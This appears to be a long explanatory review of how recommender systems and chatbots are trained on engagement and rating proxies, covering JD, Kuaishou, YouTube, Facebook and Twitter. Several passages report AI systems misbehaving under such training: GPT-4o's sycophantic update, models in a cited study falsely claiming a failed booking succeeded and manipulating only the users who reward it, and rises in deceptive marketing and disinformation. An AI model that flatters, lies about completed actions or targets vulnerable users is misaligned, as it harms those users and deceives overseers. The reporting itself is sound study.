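| GRPO without the gate | 0.105 | 69.8% | 1.75% |
| GRPO-SR without the gate | 0.107 | 70.2% | 1.96% |

The paper's hallucination rate, in the last column, is the share of generated codes that match no product, measured offline. It does not count irrelevant recommendations or anything that shoppers saw. An invalid code wastes one of the model's suggestions because the app has no product to show.

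Plain GRPO raised the reward score by 15% but also raised the rate of invalid codes from 4.96% to 6.03%. This is over-optimisation in a broad sense, because training on the score harmed a property that the score didn't measure. It is weak evidence of reward hacking, since the hit rate rose slightly in the same run. The runs without the relevance gate are better evidence. Their reward scores were higher than the supervised model's, but their hit rates were about two percentage points lower. Zou and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to produce real products that the reward model scored highly but shoppers did not want. These runs also produced the fewest invalid codes, so choosing a model by its invalid rate alone would have meant choosing the worst of them.

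In a month-long live test, JD gave the supervised model and the GRPO-SR model 10% of traffic each. The supervised model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% compared with the existing system. GRPO-SR raised them by 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement came from the generative model, and RL added 1.0 percentage point for clicks and 1.4 for transactions. JD now runs GRPO-SR in full production.

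### AdaGRPO: training only where the reward model is reliable

A second JD team, which shared several members with the first, examined when a reward model helps. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a production ranking model as the reward model. When a shopper clicked one item but not another, the model ranks the clicked item higher about 76% of the time. It learned from products that JD had already shown people, so it is least reliable on rare and new products.

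The team had a policy generate 50 products for each shopper and found the one the shopper chose. Reordering the list by reward score moved that product up by only half a place on average. But it moved up by 23 places in the roughly 12% of cases where the policy had ranked it low and the reward model could clearly tell it from unrelated products.

AdaGRPO turns the two conditions into a switch:

loss = supervised loss + λ × α × GRPO loss

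The constant λ sets the overall strength of RL. The switch α is 1 when a training example passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The first check passes if the policy ranks the right product outside its top third. The second passes if the reward model ranks that product in its top third and five unrelated products in its bottom tenth. Examples that fail either check are used only for supervised learning.

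| Training | Right product among top 10 | Invalid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Plain GRPO | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO with a supervised term | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 0.27% |

Plain GRPO raised the average click score for the top ten from 0.198 to 0.216 but lowered the hit rate, as expected with over-optimisation. Adding a supervised term raised the score to 0.239 but barely improved the hit rate over supervised training alone. The hit rate dropped sharply when the researchers used more examples for RL, so they kept to one week of logs and about 175,000 shopping histories.

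JD tested two of these methods live, each against the production system of the time:

| Metric | GRPO with a supervised term (1–15 March) | AdaGRPO (24–31 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Product page views | +0.09% | +0.43% |
| Click rate | −0.09% | +0.27% |
| Time spent | +0.01% | +0.23% |

None of the changes in the first column is statistically significant, but all of those in the second are. Higher reward scores brought no measurable gain in engagement until the team restricted RL to cases where the reward model could be trusted. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is only suggestive, because the dates and control groups differed. They did not test plain GRPO on shoppers.

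Replacing the reward model with a teacher model does not remove the problem. In *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site, to match a teacher's probabilities instead of maximising a reward. The basic method recommended popular products more heavily than GRPO did, because the teacher favoured them and each round of training repeated that preference. Using separate teachers for popular and unpopular products reduced the bias. The revised system raised the value of sales by 3.4% in a 15-day live test.

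### Ad text and chatbots

Recommenders can only select existing items, so the worst result of overrating one is a bad choice from the catalogue. A system that writes text has far more ways to earn a high score, including flattery and false claims.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write advertising copy that people click on. Advertisers on Facebook can ask for alternative versions of their text. Earlier models learned to write these by imitating curated examples. For AdLlama, engineers trained a reward model on the past performance of ads and then used RL to favour text with higher predicted click rates. In a ten-week live test with almost 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad variations, click rates were 6.7% higher than with an imitation model (p = 0.03). Higher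 click rates do not show whether the text described the products accurately or whether people were glad they had clicked.

Chai, whose app lets people talk with chatbot characters, rewarded replies that kept users engaged in the conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe training a reward model on signals from real chats, such as whether the user kept talking after a reply. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method resembles OneRec's selection step more than GRPO, because RL did not change the chatbot's parameters. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

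These effects are far larger than any on a video feed. One reason is that the chatbot started from a 2021 language model with six billion parameters that nobody had tuned for engagement. Another is that a chatbot can tailor each sentence to the person reading it. As with return visits to Kuaishou, longer conversations and higher retention do not show that users benefited, since a reply might score well by making a lonely user reluctant to leave.

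### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. It explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

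OpenAI trains its chat models by RL on several reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, and users in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The live tests could not have caught the problem by themselves because, like the new reward, they largely measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

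Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o even without that update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained, and the company restored it for paying users. OpenAI did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Users' attachment could mean that GPT-4o served them well or that it told them what they wanted to hear, and we cannot tell which from ratings alone.

### Experiments with simulated user approval

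Outside researchers cannot train a model on the ratings users give ChatGPT, so they have used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, in conversations with users simulated by another language model. These users rated the conversations, and training made the kinds of reply they rated highly more likely.

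The models reliably learned to win approval in harmful ways. In a booking task, a model claimed to have made a reservation when the booking had failed. In therapy-like conversations, models encouraged destructive behaviour that users wanted to hear defended. Most worryingly, even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to such manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving normally with the rest.

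A language model can be this selective because its output depends on everything in the conversation, so training can teach it one response for users who reward flattery and another for users who do not. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed this behavior because they rarely contained the cues that triggered it. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using another model to remove bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

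El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. The models won more approval, but their misconduct also increased. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation.

Both studies show that this kind of training can produce deception without anyone asking for it. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens in products. A language model played the users, and Williams and colleagues gave some of these simulated users a weakness that the trained model could find. Real people may notice a false claim, for example when they arrive at a restaurant that has no record of their booking, and they rate few of the answers they read. The experiments also mainly rewarded approval, whereas OpenAI combined ratings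 with other signals intended to keep the model honest and safe.

Ratings from real users were only one part of the reward in the GPT-4o update, but they still appear to have pushed a widely used model towards flattery. Users noticed within days because the model flattered almost everyone. The experiments suggest that a model could also learn to mislead only the few people who reward it for doing so, which would be much harder to notice. A company could look for this by comparing how its model treats different kinds of users before and after training on their ratings. A change that affected one person in fifty would barely change the average over all users.

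## Why are users so hard to model, and how are policies tested without a model?

The rules of chess determine what each move does, so a chess program can use them as a perfect simulator and play millions of practice games against itself without harming anyone. Nobody has such rules for how people respond to videos. Chen and colleagues, who built YouTube's REINFORCE system, considered realistic simulation of recommendation data "non-viable". They could learn what reward an untried video would earn only by recommending it to a real person. Companies therefore judge new policies using estimates from old logs, imperfect simulators, randomly chosen recommendations and live tests.

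### What a simulator would have to reproduce

An app can record what people do, but it cannot observe their interests. Someone who watches three videos about back pain may have a bad back, be training as a physiotherapist or be looking after a parent, and each would want different videos next month. Researchers call this a partially observed Markov decision process, because the system receives only clues about the user's state. The systems described so far use a summary of logged behaviour in place of that state.

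The logged data is also sparse. Chen and colleagues point out that most users have seen only a small fraction of the items and have given explicit feedback on even fewer. Older recommenders chose many of the items users did see.

Users' interests shift, and new videos arrive constantly. In robotics, engineers often make small changes to a policy and collect fresh data after each one. The YouTube team rejected this approach because its catalogue and users changed too quickly and feedback arrived too slowly. Rewards that arrive hours or days after a choice add to the delay.

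Factors outside the app, such as an exam, an election or a rival app, can also change what people watch, and the log may not record the cause.

### Facebook's check on the problem itself

Engineers who choose the wrong states, actions or rewards for an RL problem may train a policy that makes live metrics worse. They may also spend weeks tuning the algorithm when the fault lies in the data. The checking tool in Facebook's Horizon platform, mentioned earlier, looks for such mistakes before training.

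Gauci and colleagues describe a tool that identifies which features matter. After its model learns to predict the next state and the reward, the tool replaces one feature at a time with that feature's average value and measures how much worse the predictions become.

If masking the action does not change predictions of the next state, the policy's choices apparently do not influence what follows, and engineers need to reconsider the actions. The tool also checks for a feature that both responds to actions and predicts rewards. Suppose the state consists of a person's age and the number of notifications sent that day. Sending a notification changes the count, but if only age predicts visits, no choice made now affects later rewards through the state, so a bandit would be enough.

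Gauci and colleagues report that the tool caught many badly defined problems, but they don't say how many, and they acknowledge that its rules of thumb will miss some. Neither check detects important information missing from the state. The tool can also report influence where there is only correlation. For example, if the old system sent notifications mainly to people who were about to visit anyway, and the state doesn't include the information it used to pick them, sending will appear to cause visits.

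### Estimating a policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation reweights an old log instead of using a simulator, but a session's importance weight is the product of one ratio per choice. If the ratio is 2 at each of 20 choices, the weight is 2²⁰, or about one million.

A small example shows how quickly this ruins an estimate. Suppose an app chooses between two videos at every step. The old policy chose at random, and the new one picks its preferred video with probability p. The average weight is always 1, but the average squared weight after T steps is:

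[2p² + 2(1−p)²]ᵀ

The variance of the weights is this number minus 1. Dividing the number of logged sessions by the average squared weight gives a rough measure of how many sessions' worth of information remains.

| New policy's probability p | Average squared weight, 20 steps | Useful sessions per million, 20 steps | Useful sessions per million, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 456,000 | 19,800 |
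| 75% | 87 | 11,500 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | About 1 | Fewer than 1 |

A log can therefore support an estimate over a long sequence only if the new policy behaves much like the old one. A user who makes 30 requests a day makes 900 in a month, so exact weighting over a month won't work for any policy that differs much from the old one.

Engineers reduce the variance by accepting some bias. YouTube kept only one ratio per choice. Horizon runs six estimators during training, including one that uses a learned reward model and several that combine such a model with importance weights. The combined estimators have low bias if either the reward model or the recorded probabilities are accurate. On one Facebook dataset, an RL policy's estimated total reward was roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times that of the logged system, but Gauci and colleagues report no live result for comparison.

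Three of Horizon's estimators were designed for bandit problems and are biased over longer sequences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that researchers often evaluate recommenders this way, as if each choice were separate, which can give inaccurate results when choices are connected over time. Treating choices as separate makes the estimate steadier because it leaves out some of the delayed effects that RL is supposed to capture.

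### Simulators built on assumptions and logs

A simulator avoids extreme weights by generating new responses, but any error in its model of people affects the result. *RecSim* (Mladenov, Jain and colleagues, 2019) presents Google's toolkit, which leaves that model to the researcher, who chooses how users' preferences, hidden states and choices work. The toolkit is useful for testing whether an algorithm can exploit a known pattern, as in the SlateQ simulations, but it provides no evidence that real people follow that pattern. The survey *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the user models in RecSim and several similar toolkits "overly simplistic".

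Alibaba fitted its simulator to data instead. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) used about 400 million records of Taobao shoppers who had received randomly chosen search rankings. One neural network learned to generate shoppers and their requests. Another learned to simulate whether shoppers would buy, turn the page or leave, and a third was trained to distinguish simulated behaviour from real behaviour.

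A policy trained in such a simulator will find whatever earns the most reward there, including reward that exists only because of the simulator's mistakes. Shi and colleagues observed this with a powerful RL algorithm, which could do well in Virtual Taobao and poorly on the real site. The simulator was most accurate for policies close to the old one, but those offered little improvement. The researchers' solution was to penalise unusually large actions (an action here is a list of numbers, a, that sets the ranking):

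adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the penalty halves the reward for an action of size 1.01. On the real site, the policy trained with this penalty consistently beat the one trained without it. It also produced a purchase on 10.1% of result pages, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two supervised methods, and raised revenue by more than 2%. Both supervised methods learned from the same historical data, so the test supports the use of the simulator. It doesn't show how the policy compared with Taobao's usual search engine.

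Virtual Taobao also leaves out most long-term effects. When a shopper buys something or leaves, the simulator draws the next request from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the shopper has just seen, a limitation that *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises. A policy trained in the simulator can learn how to keep someone turning pages, but not how its rankings might change what that person looks for next week.

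Simulators also go out of date. Shi and colleagues trained policies on one day's data and tested them in simulators fitted to data from a day, a week and a month later. Performance fell over time, and a policy trained in a simpler simulator that only copied logged behaviour did worse than random choice after a month.

### From simulated gains to live ones

Kuaishou's simulator combines fitted and assumed behaviour. As Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *KuaiSim*, explain, a neural network trained on logs predicts clicks, likes and other immediate responses, while hand-written rules determine when people leave. Each simulated user starts a session with a stock of patience, loses it faster when the videos are unsatisfying and leaves when it runs low. Another part of the simulator sets the chance of returning the next day:

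P(return) = personal tendency + λ × immediate reward + constant

The researchers therefore assumed that people who respond well to the videos are more likely to come back. Under this assumption, any policy that raises immediate reward in KuaiSim also raises retention, so the simulator cannot test whether the two rise together in real life. Its results for RLUR, the method that trains on return times, match those of the simulated test described earlier. That test predicted a gain in next-day retention more than fifty times the gain measured in the live test.

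KuaiSim predicts clicks moderately well, ranking a logged click above a logged non-click about 72% of the time. Zhao and colleagues compare it with other simulators but report no live test, and they note that little research exists on how to evaluate simulators. Researchers still rely on simulated results. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) uses 19 simulator configurations to test a method that varies how many items a recommender considers. It reports up to 5.21 times the catalogue diversity of the best competing method, though the gain will probably differ with real users.

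Pinterest's *RecoMind* offers a rare direct comparison of simulated and live results. Its simulator is an ordinary supervised model, trained on 700 million video sessions to predict how a person will respond to the next video. The RL policy chooses a video, the model predicts the response, and the simulator adds both to the person's history. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that the person will save the video. Engineers then tested the policy live on 40 million users.

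| Measure | Simulated change | Live change |
|---|---|---|
| Videos watched | +2.9% | +8.85% |
| Videos watched for at least 10 seconds | +9.1% | +15.81% |
| Videos saved | +4.8% | +3.69% |
| Videos hidden | −2.5% | Not reported |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of change for all three measures that can be compared, but it underestimated the gains in viewing and overestimated the gain in saves. The live gains in viewing are far larger than most reported for other video platforms. One likely reason is that the baseline ranked videos only by the predicted chance of a save, so it was not directly designed to increase viewing.

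RecoMind's policy starts from the weights of the same supervised model that acts as its simulator and supplies its reward. The engineers consider this safer because it tends to keep the policy close to the existing system. However, testing in the simulator cannot reveal an error in the model, because the policy and the simulator share that error.

Other researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), an agent reads each page of recommendations as text, with a title and short description for each item. Such an agent may judge descriptions sensibly, but it doesn't get bored, stay up too late or have friends on the platform.

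### KuaiRand: what people do with random videos

Random recommendations show how people respond to videos that a recommender would not have chosen for them. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment of about two weeks in which Kuaishou sometimes replaced one recommended video with a random choice from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The company recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes, viewing time and an explicit signal of dislike.

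The published data contain 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users, or about 43 each. Anyone can use them to check whether a model trained on ordinary logs correctly predicts responses to videos the old recommender did not select. However, the random videos came from a pool that excluded spam and made up a tiny fraction of the 32 million videos in the wider dataset. The researchers also dropped users who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which probably favours heavy users.

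KuaiRand also measures responses to single videos much better than responses to sequences. With 7,583 videos in the pool, the chance of drawing a particular sequence of two random videos is about 1 in 57 million. The random videos appeared among ordinary recommendations, so the data cannot show what would happen to someone given a very different feed for a month.

The KuaiSim paper cites KuaiRand's random exposure as an advantage of its simulator. But it reports 1,436,609 interactions in its data, the same number that Gao and colleagues list for ordinary recommendations in that version of the dataset. The simulator may therefore have inherited the old recommenders' selection bias.

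### When a recommender trains on its own effects

Without random exposure or some other correction, the effects of a recommender's past choices can look like users' preferences in its data. Suppose two videos are equally good, everyone who sees either one clicks on it, and each starts with one click. At every visit, the app shows one of the two, with a probability equal to that video's share of all clicks so far.

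Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Each video's share of the clicks eventually settles, but chance determines where, and every split is equally likely. In half of all runs, one video ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks. An engineer who counted clicks would conclude that people preferred that video, and each retraining would appear to confirm this.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: the app counts clicks without dividing them by the number of times it showed each video, it never explores independently of past clicks, and the videos are equally good. If the app compared click rates, it would find both were 100%. Differences in quality can also weaken the loop. In the ten-item simulation by Chen and colleagues at YouTube, one round of uncorrected learning raised the best item's share from 1.8% to 4.5%. If each new policy produced the log for the next,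 the same formula would give 8.3% after two rounds and 46% after ten. In that case, the loop would delay the discovery of the best item but not prevent it.

Recommendations can change users as well as the data. Someone who sees mostly short clips may lose patience with longer videos. The log then correctly records a preference for short clips, so reweighting the data will not remove it. The next model will recommend even more of them. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) argue in *SARDINE* that simulators need to model both the effect of recommendations on users and the effect of biased data on later versions of the system.

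### What a live test can miss

A live test measures how real people respond, and it handles outside events well because a holiday or news story affects both the test and control groups. But most published tests of RL recommenders last from a few days to a few weeks. When Kuaishou trained on return times, its fastest gains came only after 80 days, and harms could take just as long to appear.

On a social platform, what one person sees often affects people in the other group, which the usual comparison assumes does not happen. If a new policy leads people to share more videos, some will reach friends in the control group, who may then visit more often too, so the measured difference would understate the effect. Even a perfectly run test on 1% of users would miss how creators respond to a full launch. Few creators have a reason to change what they make when 1% of viewers receive a policy that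 favours angry videos, but many might when everyone does. The two groups can also influence each other through the training data if engineers retrain both models on a shared log.

A test can also find only the harms that someone chooses to measure. RecoMind counts hidden videos in its simulation but leaves them out of its table of live results. It presents the live gains in viewing and saves as evidence of greater satisfaction, although it reports no survey of users.

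Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company looks for them. Suppose a serious problem affects 1 in 10,000 people, and a new policy makes it 50% more common. In a test with 100,000 people in each group, there would be about 10 cases under the old policy and 15 under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across a billion users, the same increase would mean 50,000 more people with the problem.

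Many systems retrain every day, so a larger test that ran for a year would measure the effects of hundreds of successive models, and the next one might behave differently. A test long enough to detect changes in habits, opinions or wellbeing also exposes people to the policy for months. That makes it a partial launch, so no test before launch can measure these effects. To measure them, a company has to keep a randomly chosen group on the old system after everyone else has moved to the new one.

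## What goes wrong when engagement stands in for what users value?

An app can record how long people watch, but not what they get out of it. For ordinary content, watch time and value tend to rise together, because people usually finish videos they like and abandon dull ones. Problems arise when a ranker picks only the videos that score highest on watch time from a very large pool. Many of those videos are good, but many others hold attention by other means, such as a provocation or a cliffhanger.

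A simple invented model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that each video's watch-time score is its value to the viewer plus its "pull", and that value and pull are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. The correlation between score and value is then 0.71. The table describes the top-scoring video in pools of different sizes. All figures are averages, measured in standard deviations of value above the typical video.

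| Videos to choose from | Score of the winner | Value of the winner | Highest value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Half of the winning video's score comes from pull. The gap in value between the winner and the best video available grows with the pool, from 0.45 in the smallest to 1.42 in the largest. But in this model, choosing from a larger pool still raises the winner's value. More engagement can leave people worse off only if whatever holds their attention also harms them in some way.

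### Two selves, one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still wastes some of their time, because it infers what they want from what they do. The paper compares it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, when some of the guests who ate the chips may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

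Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model counts only what the reflective self values as a benefit. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- v̄ is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
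- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

The expected results are:

items per session = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit per session = (v̄−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants. The second covers the items that the impulsive self goes on to consume, each of which brings no benefit and a loss of W. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

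With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

If each item is a three-minute video, raising p from 0 to 0.75 increases watch time from 15 to 24 minutes but cuts the benefit from 5 to 2. A ten-item session can have a benefit of 10 or 0, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone. A platform that kept making its content more moreish would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit.

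Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be worth more to people. If v̄ = 2 + p, for example, the benefit peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. Sessions are longest, at about 14.5 items, when p is 0.905 and the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until p reaches 0.55.

In the model, return visits don't show how satisfied a person is. A person keeps returning as long as the expected benefit is above zero, whether it is 5 or 0.1.

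These results depend on the strong assumptions that items are independent draws, content doesn't adapt during the session, and people correctly anticipate how a visit will turn out. The model also treats the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants. But some people may regret an evening of comedy clips because they think they ought to have been working, even though they enjoyed it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do on a real platform.

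### How weights decide a ranking

Most feeds rank posts by the weighted sum of predicted responses described earlier, so the weights can determine which post comes first. Twitter's 2023 weights, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and −74 for negative feedback, such as asking to see less of something.

Suppose one post is meant to start an argument and another explains a new tax rule. The table uses invented probabilities for one user and leaves out all other responses.

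| Response | Weight | Argument: probability | Argument: points | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 6% | 0.060 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 3% | 0.405 | 1% | 0.135 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.2% | −0.148 | 0.05% | −0.037 |
| Total | | | **0.287** | | **0.258** |

The argument ranks first, even though this user is five times as likely to like the explanation. If the reply weight falls from 13.5 to 5, the argument's total drops to 0.032 and the explanation's to 0.173, so the explanation ranks first. The order changes because engineers gave replies a lower weight, while the predictions stayed the same.

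X, formerly Twitter, published a larger part of its code in August 2026. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release includes the parameters for weighing different signals. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the code with the help of AI, reports that a reply now has a weight of 5, a like 0.5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20.

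The report weight of −234 applies to the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, not to the number of reports it has received, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some people have claimed. Rare actions need large weights to affect the ranking at all. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.023 points, about as much as a 5% chance of a like raises it.

The choice of signals matters as much as their weights. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently did not include predictions of whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling, though it did count opening a conversation and staying for two minutes. Narayanan welcomed the omission, arguing that rewarding these pauses amplifies posts that people can't help staring at but would never share. X's 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If the model's output is in plain seconds,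 a predicted 30 seconds of viewing adds 0.12 points, as much as a 24% chance of a like.

In October 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the models have. The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim may hold attention as well as a useful explanation does.

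None of this ranking is RL. X's code includes a bandit for trying out little-seen posts, but it is off by default.

### Changing the proxy at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube's recommender once favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the drop because it believed the change gave viewers more value.

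A 2016 paper by YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin describes how a later ranker used watch time. They trained a neural network to predict clicks but weighted each clicked video by how long the viewer watched it, so that the network's output approximated expected watch time. Suppose 10% of people click on one video and stay for a minute on average, while 4% click on another and stay for six minutes. Ranking by clicks would put the first video higher, but ranking by expected watch time would favor the second, which averages 0.24 minutes per showing compared with 0.10. This too was supervised learning, years before YouTube published its RL tests.

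Watch time is a better proxy than clicks because a misleading thumbnail can't easily keep someone watching, but it favors longer videos. A two-minute video that shows how to fix a leaking tap earns less credit than a rambling ten-minute one that people sit through. The two-selves model also shows how people can willingly keep watching after they stop benefiting. The 20% fall in views shows how strongly the choice of metric affected what people watched, but not whether they were better off.

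Facebook changed its proxy in January 2018, announcing that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, over passive viewing. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that under the new ranking a like was originally worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment or reshare 30.

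Facebook's researchers reportedly found that the change had made Facebook an angrier place. Misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and some publishers and political parties had turned to posts that provoked outrage because those posts spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Facebook responded that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

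The party's estimate is a participant's impression, and the Journal's account is not a controlled measurement of the whole change. But the account does point to people who make posts responding to the weights, which a model of one user leaves out. A proxy that works on existing posts can therefore get worse as these people learn what it rewards.

A later change came closer to testing the effect of a single weight. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had at first counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Its data scientists then found that posts drawing this reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020, the company cut the weight to zero. According to the Post, people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. If so, the weight on angry reactions had exposed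 people to more of this content without increasing engagement.

Here too RL played no part.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Published weights don't show which posts people see, because the trained models and the data stay private. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore examined users' timelines directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed.

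Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions in it and their own reaction, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomised only the order of the tweets and did not assign people to different feeds, so the audit compares two selections of tweets for the same person at one moment.

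The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the chronological results.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
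| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. This is roughly what we would expect if engagement were a good proxy for what users value in ordinary content but a poor one for some of the most engaging content. Twitter's own live tests had found that the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the site. The ranker was trained with supervised learning to predict engagement, so it amplified anger without any RL.

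Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets for each person, they kept the ten that the person rated highest. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

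Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect proxy too. A person may sincerely prefer never to hear from political opponents, but a feed built on that preference could harm political life in ways that questions about individual tweets would not detect.

The audit has several limitations. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. It measured reactions immediately after reading, and those reactions may not last. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because writers who had already learned to provoke would have made the chronological timeline angrier too.

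### The platforms' reply

Companies respond that they don't rely on engagement alone. A Twitter article on Google's TensorFlow blog (TensorFlow, 2019) claimed that both the company's metrics and its user surveys showed greater satisfaction when the best tweets came first. The small overall preference in the audit is consistent with this, but an average over all tweets can hide the opposite result for political ones.

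Besides changing which behaviour it counts, YouTube uses surveys, described by Goodrow, that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Only videos rated four or five count as "valued watchtime". YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would respond. In the earlier test of a questionnaire-trained ranker, reported satisfaction and watch time both rose, so the two can improve together, at least for a week.

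Twitter's formula also penalized tweets that users were likely to complain about. Negative feedback had a weight of −74, so a 1% chance of it lowered a tweet's score by 0.74 points, more than a guaranteed like would raise it. Narayanan considered this high weight a good feature because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. But the penalty works only if people complain about the content they regret, and someone who has just watched 20 moreish videos may not have complained about any of them.

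Facebook users can now tell their feed in ordinary language what to show more or less of, using tools described in Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Language models interpret each request, and the ranker combines it with what it has inferred from likes, comments and viewing. Meta claims that this makes recommendations more relevant, but the announcement provides no test results.

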